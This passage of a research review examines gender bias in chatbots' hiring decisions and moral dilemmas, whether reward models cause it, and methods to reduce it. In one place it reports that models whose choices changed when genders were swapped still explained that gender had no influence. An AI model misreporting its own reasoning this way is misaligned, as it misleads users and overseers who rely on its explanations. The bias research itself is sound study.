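A related experiment studied race rather than gender and used a separate reward model. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with several preference methods and measured its bias against African Americans. To detect covert bias, they compared how strongly the model linked personality traits and jobs with speakers of African American English and of Standard American English. None of the methods changed the overall pattern of associations much. Supervised fine-tuning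 beforehand made the associations harder to shift.

One of these methods, RLOO, is a form of reinforcement learning. Its reward model, OffsetBias-8B, had avoided racial stereotypes in Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests, but training against it left the policy's dialect associations largely intact. One likely reason is that these associations affect few of the answers in ordinary preference data, so the reward model could rarely correct them.

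### Whom do chatbots hire?

Most evidence about released chatbots comes from hiring tests. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 13 models applications for real US job postings and asked whether to advance the candidate to a phone interview. The gender test used 48,048 pairs of otherwise identical applications, one with a woman's name and one with a man's.

Ten models answered yes to women significantly more often than to men, by between 0.18 and 5.80 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear preference. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model and the only one from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 points.

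Most of these differences are small. Gemma 4 31B made the same decision for both candidates in 98 percent of pairs. Claude 3 Haiku, which had the largest gap, accepted only the woman in 3,926 pairs and only the man in 1,137.

The preference for women extends beyond American applications. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models rate Japanese-language CVs on a ten-point scale. CVs with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the models. The researchers also cite a study by Rozado of 22 models and 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favoured women.

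Whether a model favors women or men can depend on the question it is asked. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Overall, these were 14 percent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, and usually rated her as better qualified. But all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. The overall pay gap was under 3 cents per dollar. A general preference for women would explain the hiring decisions but not the lower pay offers.

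The order of the options can matter even more. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave six open models 332,044 job adverts from an Indian government website and asked them to choose between two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" and "Ms. X", then asked again with the titles in reverse order. The table shows the share of choices that went to the woman in each order, and the simple average of the two.

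| Model | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 99% | 93% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73% | 99% | 86% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61% | 80% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17% | 20% | 18% |
| Ministral 8B | 1% | 100% | 51% |

Three of the six models favour women in both candidate orders and only two favour men in both, although the paper's abstract describes most of the models as tending to favour men. Ministral 8B seems to pick whichever candidate comes first, so testing it in only one order would have shown an almost total preference for one gender.

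Llama 3.1 8B favoured women by 0.84 points in the audit by Gao and colleagues, but here it chose the man in 59 percent of cases. Both results are statistically solid. The tests differ in country, in how they signal gender, and in whether the model judges one candidate at a time or chooses between two. It therefore isn't clear which preference one would need to trace to a reward model.

### Whom do chatbots protect?

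The direction of the preference is more consistent in moral dilemmas about violence. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) asked GPT-4 whether harassing someone would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), it answered 1 every time when the victim was a woman and averaged 3.3 when the victim was a man. A similar gap appeared for abuse but not for torture. GPT-4 averaged 3.6 when asked about sacrificing one person of unstated gender, so it rated harassing a woman as less acceptable than letting someone die.

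Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, repeated the questions about abuse and torture with ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. Six rated abusing a man as more acceptable than abusing a woman, and none did the reverse. GPT-5.5's ratings averaged 6.1 for a man and 1.0 for a woman, while Claude Fable 5's averaged 5.1 and 4.8. Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always rejected violence, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always accepted it.

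The researchers also cite an evaluation of 19 language models on trolley problems, which force a choice between lives. The models whose choices differed most from people's had an exaggerated tendency to save female characters.

These answers may not reflect stable values. Bolzoni and Capraro used only one wording for each dilemma, and they note that in other research, small, irrelevant changes to a prompt weakened or removed a language model's gender stereotypes.

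A subtler test found a much smaller effect in the same direction. In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, Liu, Yu and Liu (2026) gave seven models conflicts, such as work or family disputes, in which two people propose different decisions. Swapping the two people's genders changed the model's choice in 8 percent of cases on average. All seven models supported the woman's proposal slightly more often than the man's, in 52 to 55 percent of cases.

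### The case for blaming reward models

Fulgu and Capraro suspect that training meant to make chatbots more inclusive has gone too far. If annotators reward answers that include women in traditionally male roles or take violence against women seriously, a reward model could learn to favour women more generally. Hoffstedde and colleagues mention a similar explanation for gender preferences in hiring, that RLHF overcorrects for text that historically favoured men.

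Some of the support comes from a test in which Fulgu and Capraro showed GPT models short phrases with a child's spelling mistakes and asked them to imagine the writer. The models often attributed stereotypically boyish phrases to girls but rarely attributed girlish ones to boys. GPT-3.5 described a girl in nine out of ten cases even when the writer mentioned drawing a self-portrait as a boy. When asked to explain, it cited diversity in five of those nine cases.

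A chatbot's explanation is weak evidence about its training, however. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, when swapping the genders alone changed a model's decision, the model's explanation often still included the claim that gender had no influence. Since explanations can be wrong in this way, they can presumably also include influences that had no effect on the decision.

The pattern in the children's phrases has not held up in newer models either. When Bolzoni and Capraro repeated the test, two of the ten models attributed boyish phrases to girls more often than girlish phrases to boys, three did the opposite, and five showed no significant difference. If all companies' reward models had learned the same preference for inclusivity, the results should be more consistent.

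Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men in hiring and that almost all later models favoured women, which they consider consistent with changes in training after 2023. This contrast is less persuasive than it first seems, because the older generation consists of one model and the preference for women doesn't keep growing among the later ones. OpenAI's models went from 1.85 points in favour of women with GPT-4o-mini to no clear preference with GPT-5.4-mini.

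GPT-3.5's results also fit the hypothesis poorly. It was the only model to favour men in hiring, yet it attributed boyish phrases to girls more often than GPT-4 or GPT-4o did. The researchers may have tested different versions of it, but a single shift towards inclusivity can't easily explain why it leaned towards men in one test and towards girls in the other.

Gao and colleagues also argue that a single mechanism may have shifted both gender and racial preferences, since models that favour women tend to favour applicants with distinctively Black names. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the gender and race gaps is 0.31, but it falls to −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo, the one older model.

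The dilemmas about violence remain the best support for a common cause, because six models from five companies lean the same way and none leans the other way. That cause could be the companies' reward models, but it could also be a human attitude that the models learned from ordinary text before RLHF. Bolzoni and Capraro point to experiments in which participants were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman.

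### Other explanations

Public reward models did not all favour the same gender in the pronoun tests. If reward models were the source of the chatbots' preference for women, one might expect the public ones to share it. Companies' private reward models may be different, but nobody outside the companies can check. It is circular to infer that a private reward model favours women because the chatbot does, and then use the reward model to explain the chatbot.

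Pretraining is a plausible alternative source of these preferences. The base version of Nemotron Nano 3 already favoured women by 3.3 points in hiring. For nearly all of 84 occupations, the base version of OLMo 3 7B wrote stories about women more often than their share of the US workforce would suggest. These results conflict with the overcorrection hypothesis, which assumes that base models favour men and that later training reverses this. Recent base models learn from web text that earlier chatbots wrote, so they may have absorbed some of those chatbots' preferences.

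SFT is the other obvious candidate, since it produced most of the measured shift in OLMo 3 7B and the largest increase in bias against gender-diverse people in Llama 13B. Both SFT and preference data can reflect a company's written policies. If a company tells annotators to take violence against women seriously, that policy can influence the example answers, the choices between answers and the instructions the company adds to each conversation. Bolzoni and Capraro tested nearly all their models through public apps, where these instructions could have affected the results.

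Even a change that first appears during reinforcement learning could be the drift that occurs with a neutral reward model.

### What would connect a chatbot to its reward model

In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, the prompt gives the candidate's gender and the answer is just "yes" or "no". The relevant test is whether the reward model favours "yes" over "no" more strongly for a woman than for a man with the same CV. A constant bonus for women would raise the scores of both answers equally and cancel out, so comparing scores for "she" and "he" would not be the right test for most hiring audits.

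Write f and m for the prompts with the woman's and the man's name. The formula for the ideal RLHF policy then gives the change in the gender gap, measured in the log-odds of "yes":

change in gap = (1/β) · { [ r(f, yes) − r(f, no) ] − [ r(m, yes) − r(m, no) ] }

Suppose the reward model prefers "yes" to "no" by 0.52 points for the woman and 0.50 for the man. With β = 0.1, the gap between their log-odds of a "yes" grows by 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. If training would otherwise have left both candidates with a 50 percent chance, the woman's chance would now be about 55 percent. A difference far too small to notice in the reward model could therefore produce a larger gap in the chatbot than most of those the hiring audits found.

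None of the hiring audits measured these four scores. Researchers could measure them if a developer released its reward model along with the policy from just before and just after reinforcement learning. They would use the reward model to score "yes" and "no" for thousands of CVs under both names, then check whether the policy's gender gap changed most on the CVs where the formula predicts the largest change. A match across individual CVs would be much harder to attribute to pretraining or SFT than an average preference for women.

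Gaebler and colleagues planted a bias in the labels in an experiment and traced it into the policy, which suggests that a link between reward models and chatbots' gender preferences is possible. To test for this link in commercial chatbots, the companies would have to run the comparison themselves or give outside researchers access to the reward models and earlier versions of the policies.

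## What reduces the preference or its transmission, and at what cost?

Changes to the preference data, the reward model and policy training have each reduced some measure of bias, but no study discussed here eliminated gender bias from a trained policy. Researchers have mostly tested changes to the data or the reward model by measuring bias in the reward model alone, so the effect on a policy is a prediction. One exception is the written rubric of Gaebler and colleagues, which passed on little of the bias planted in the labels. Changes to policy training have the most direct evidence, because researchers tested the policies themselves.

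### Adding random prefixes to the preference data

The reward models that Kumar and colleagues trained on Reddit data strongly favoured answers that began with "I am a woman." To weaken this preference, the researchers added three copies of every training pair, keeping the original label but putting a randomly chosen prefix ("I am a woman.", "I am a man." or nothing) in front of each answer.

This works because a random prefix is unrelated to which answer people preferred. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the loss is 0.13. A one-point bonus for the woman prefix increases the lead to three points when the prefix is on the chosen answer and reduces it to one point when the prefix is on the rejected answer. The losses are then 0.05 and 0.31, which average 0.18. Because the bonus increases the average loss, training reduces the bonus.

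In a reward model built from Llama 2 7B, the win rate between the woman and man prefixes moved close to 50 percent. Prefixes also had much less effect on the model's accuracy at picking the better answer, and its accuracy on ordinary answers hardly fell. However, the model developed a marked preference for answers with no prefix. Kumar and colleagues think it had learned to recognise unnecessary text, although the random prefixes give it no obvious reason to. The preference is probably small, since it rarely changed which of two different answers won.

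Adding gender prefixes to the training data also made race prefixes less influential, and adding race prefixes did the same for gender prefixes, but adding the matching prefixes worked better. All these prefixes have the form "I am ...", so the result doesn't show that the reward model would also ignore a pronoun in a story or the gender of the user.

The method assumes that a prefix never changes which answer people prefer, which is reasonable for most legal questions. But if someone asks how women on building sites deal with harassment, readers may have good reason to prefer an answer from a woman, and the random copies train the reward model to ignore this.

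### Training a reward model under a fairness constraint

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, leave the data alone and change the reward model's training objective. For each group of people g, they calculate how much probability the reward model gives, on average, to the answer that people preferred:

q(g) = average of σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) over the pairs from group g

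If q is 0.74 for men's pairs and 0.68 for women's, the reward model predicts men's choices better. Training adds a penalty when the gap exceeds a chosen limit, and keeps increasing the penalty's weight while the gap stays above that limit.

The researchers test three versions of this constraint:

- Demographic parity requires q to be about equal across groups.
- Equalized odds requires this separately for the pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and for those it ranks incorrectly.
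- Counterfactual fairness requires it among people who share another characteristic that may legitimately matter, such as age.

Despite its name, the third version doesn't swap anyone's gender. None of the three requires equal scores for "she" and "he". A reward model could predict women's and men's choices equally well and still add half a point to every answer containing "he". The constraints therefore address unequal agreement with annotators rather than a pronoun preference.

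Choi and colleagues also derive a limit on how unfair a policy can become during RLHF:

gap(policy) ≤ gap(starting model) + √( 2 · KL )

KL is the divergence between the policy and the starting model. The limit holds whether or not the reward model is fair, but it is very loose. A gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the limit is uninformative once the KL divergence reaches 0.5. Best-of-n sampling with only four answers gives a KL divergence of about ln 4 − 3/4 = 0.64.

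A second theorem compares two policies trained with the same β, one against the constrained reward model and one against an ordinary one. The first policy's gap is no larger than the second's, apart from a small error term. Within that error, the constraint won't make the policy less fair, but there is no guarantee that it will make the policy noticeably fairer. The step from a smaller gap in the reward model to a smaller gap in the policy also needs testing, because a policy learns from the scores of its own answers, which may differ a lot from the labelled pairs on which the constraint applies.

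Choi and colleagues used their reward models to choose answers to BBQ questions and to pick the best of ten generated texts. They didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning, so their experiments don't test whether a trained policy would inherit less bias. On BBQ questions with too little information to answer, Gemma 2 2B had a bias score of 14.7. With reward models built from Gemma, the score was 6.8 under demographic parity, 10.6 under counterfactual fairness and 13.0 under equalized odds. Accuracy on these questions fell by about one point at most. The bias score improved less for two other language models.

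These scores combine many kinds of bias, so the improvement for gender is unknown. The comparison is also with the original language model, and without an unconstrained reward model trained on the same data, it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the constraint.

### Repairing a finished reward model

Li and colleagues start from an existing reward model instead. They take answers to controversial questions that a language model wrote from the perspectives of different groups, and fine-tune the reward model to score the answers in each pair equally. A second term keeps its parameters θ close to their original values θ₀:

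loss = (1 − λ) · average of ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )² + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The setting λ controls the trade-off. At λ = 1, the reward model doesn't change. At λ = 0, it could reach a perfect result by giving every answer the same score, which would make it useless.

The table shows the results for two reward models. The agreement gap is the difference in how well the reward model predicts the choices of its best-predicted and worst-predicted groups, averaged over nine attributes. The other rows are scores on the four parts of RewardBench.

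| Measure | Gemma 2B, before → after | Llama 3.2 3B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement gap (points) | 5.9 → 3.4 | 5.5 → 3.1 |
| Chat | 94.4 → 88.8 | 91.6 → 81.8 |
| Hard chat | 40.8 → 37.8 | 84.9 → 73.9 |
| Safety | 49.9 → 45.4 | 92.7 → 87.5 |
| Reasoning | 76.4 → 71.1 | 94.5 → 86.1 |

The repair cut the agreement gap by more than 40 percent, but it also made the reward models worse at judging answers. Li and colleagues put the loss at 8 percent of reward modelling ability. The Llama model lost 11 points on hard chat questions, which is a lot for a 2.4-point reduction in the gap. Some of that reduction may also come from predicting the best-served groups less well, since the researchers found that agreement can fall for these groups.

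Some loss of quality is to be expected, because the paired answers differ in content as well as perspective. If one is better argued, training the reward model to score both equally teaches it not to reward the better argument. Minimal pairs, which would differ only in perspective, would avoid this problem. Li and colleagues don't report the effect on gender separately, and the Llama model's gender gap was only 1.1 points before the repair. They also chose λ by comparing results on the test data, which tends to make a method look somewhat better than it is.

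Prompting would take fewer resources than retraining, but Elle found it unreliable. When told which demographic group to answer for, two of five reward models became more likely to reward stereotypes, one became less likely, and two changed only slightly. These prompts didn't ask the models to avoid stereotypes, so a different instruction might work better.

### Training the policy to answer matched prompts alike

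Demir and colleagues keep the reward model and change what the policy learns from it. They tested four additions to GRPO, each applied to invariant prompt pairs, where women and men should get the same advice:

- Response Matching adds a penalty when the two prompts give different probabilities for the next token.
- Reward Symmetrization uses the averaged reward described earlier, which scores each answer under both prompts.
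- Reward Expectation Matching adds a penalty when answers to the two prompts have different average scores.
- Transformed Reward Expectation Matching compares the average scores after placing both sets of answers under the same prompt.

The first two methods have clear weaknesses. Response Matching penalises harmless differences, such as "she" versus "he". Reward Symmetrization averages an answer's scores under the two prompts, so it doesn't penalise unequal scores. An answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, which beats an answer that scores 5 under both.

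Reward Expectation Matching fails because a reward model can add a constant c(x) to every score under a prompt. Suppose a policy gives women and men exactly the same answers. The answers average 4.00 points under the female prompt and 4.24 under the male prompt, only because the two constants differ. The method counts this 0.24-point gap as unequal treatment. To close it, the policy has to start giving men worse answers or women better ones, which introduces a bias the policy didn't have.

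The constant can also hide a real difference. If the answers to men were worse by 0.24 points, both averages would be 4.00 and there would be no penalty.

The transformed version avoids both errors:

1. Take the answers written for the male prompt and swap their gendered words, so that they refer to a woman.
2. Score them under the female prompt, together with the answers written for that prompt.
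3. Compare the two averages. Both contain the female prompt's constant, so it cancels.
4. Do the same under the male prompt, using the answers written for the female prompt with their gendered words swapped.

With F and M for the answers written for the female and male prompts, f and m for the prompts, and τ for the word swap, the two gaps are

gap under f = average r(f, F) − average r(f, τ(M))

gap under m = average r(m, M) − average r(m, τ(F))

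If the policy gives both groups the same answers, both gaps are zero, whatever the constants are. If its answers to men are worse by 0.24 points, the gaps are +0.24 and −0.24, and the penalty applies.

The method still compares only average scores, so a policy that gave women warm, reassuring answers and men technical ones would incur no penalty if both kinds scored equally well. The word swap also leaves names and indirect references to gender unchanged.

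### What the four methods achieved

All four methods slowed the growth of bias during training, but none prevented it. Ordinary GRPO ended with the largest gap between groups on DiscrimEval, the test of yes-or-no decisions, and the lowest free-text ratings for equal treatment. The transformed method had the best free-text ratings. Its remaining faults were mostly disclaimers and needless comments about race or gender, rather than different advice.

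Even with this method, the policy tailored its answers to each group more than it had before GRPO. Tailoring still earned extra reward because the correction is added to the ordinary reward rather than replacing it.

Doubling the correction's weight from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the DiscrimEval gap further, but it also lowered the free-text ratings, the accuracy on questions that require equal treatment, and the reward on prompts that mention no person. At 0.1, the policy kept most of the reward gained from ordinary GRPO, which suggests that the correction reduced helpfulness only slightly, as far as that reward can measure it.

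### Why forced choices missed the problem

Response Matching did well on the forced-choice tests but much worse in free text. For example, Demir and colleagues asked a policy trained this way about the role of a male or female change management executive. The man's duties included managing risk and improving performance, while the woman's included championing inclusion and tracking gender statistics. The answer for the woman also included the claim that women listen better and have more empathy.

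The next-token distributions behind these two answers were nearly the same, differing on average by 0.007 on a measure where complete disagreement would be at least 0.69. But small differences have many chances to matter in a long answer. If each token has a 1 percent chance of starting a remark about gender, a 400-token answer has a 98 percent chance of containing at least one. After the first such remark, the two answers continue from different text and can diverge further.

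A forced-choice test measures one short decision, which is close to what Response Matching trains directly. The test can therefore show that the decision is stable without measuring the tone or content of a longer answer. BBQ was even less informative here because its results didn't clearly separate any of the four methods from ordinary GRPO.

### Rewarding a policy for unbiased text

Another approach is to train a reward model specifically to detect bias. In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) had three chatbots take turns picking the most and least biased sentence from sets of four. The researchers converted these choices into scores, trained a small reward model to predict the scores, and used that model to train Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, with GRPO.

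The results for gender were modest. On ambiguous BBQ questions about gender, the share of correct "cannot be identified" answers rose from 41.0 to 44.5 percent when the policy wrote four answers per prompt during training, and to 53.7 percent when it wrote eight. With four answers, a reward model based on human judgements of stereotypes reached 44.6 percent, almost the same as the one based on chatbots' choices. On BOLD, a set of prompts for open-ended text, the average toxicity of the gender-related answers fell from 0.0060 to 0.0049.

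Some of the sentences used to train the bias reward model came from BBQ, so BBQ isn't an independent test here. The improvement did not appear with Llama 3.2 3B, where GRPO and the two other training methods tested all lowered the overall BBQ score. The BOLD figure measures toxicity, not whether women and men are treated differently. A reward model that scores one answer at a time can't detect that difference when each answer looks acceptable by itself.

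The trained policy may follow prompts less closely. Asked to fill a gap with "he/she" in a sentence about an activist, it wrote "the activist". Reddy and colleagues defend this as avoiding a forced choice between two genders, but it also ignores the user's request. Given a comment about "a jihadist" in the White House, the policy replied with a remark about a friend who had served in the US Army. Some reward models similarly avoid stereotypes by preferring irrelevant text.

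The researchers argue that the policy lost no general ability, because its score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, rose slightly. That test doesn't measure whether a model follows instructions or stays on the subject. The researchers also trained the policy on the bias score alone, so the experiment doesn't show how well that score would work alongside a reward for helpfulness.

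### When the right answer depends on gender

A method that makes answers more alike can do harm when the answers should differ. Many women need about twice as much dietary iron as men of the same age. If a developer labelled a question about iron intake invariant, the transformed method would penalise the policy for giving each group the correct figure.

To limit this risk, Demir and colleagues applied the corrections only to invariant pairs when they trained on mixed data, and kept the ordinary reward for dependent pairs. AI judges' ratings of answers to dependent prompts stayed close to the starting model's, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered them. But the transformed method was less accurate than ordinary GRPO on multiple-choice questions that require different treatment. The policy had apparently become somewhat less likely to distinguish between groups even where it should. The DiscrimEval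 gap ended as large as under ordinary GRPO, as it had with the averaged reward.

Someone also has to decide which prompts should get identical answers regardless of gender. Under Demir and colleagues' labelling policy, positively framed requests are invariant by default, and labellers who mark a prompt as dependent must name the specific content that should differ. One prompt labelled invariant is a question about which Disneyland rides a ten-year-old boy would enjoy. But requests for gift recommendations are labelled agnostic, so a tailored answer is acceptable. A parent could reasonably question this distinction between rides and gifts.

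The researchers plan to release the prompt pairs without the rating guides because they don't want to present their judgements as the truth. A developer who trains on the labels can't stay neutral in the same way, because the policy will learn whatever distinction the labels contain.
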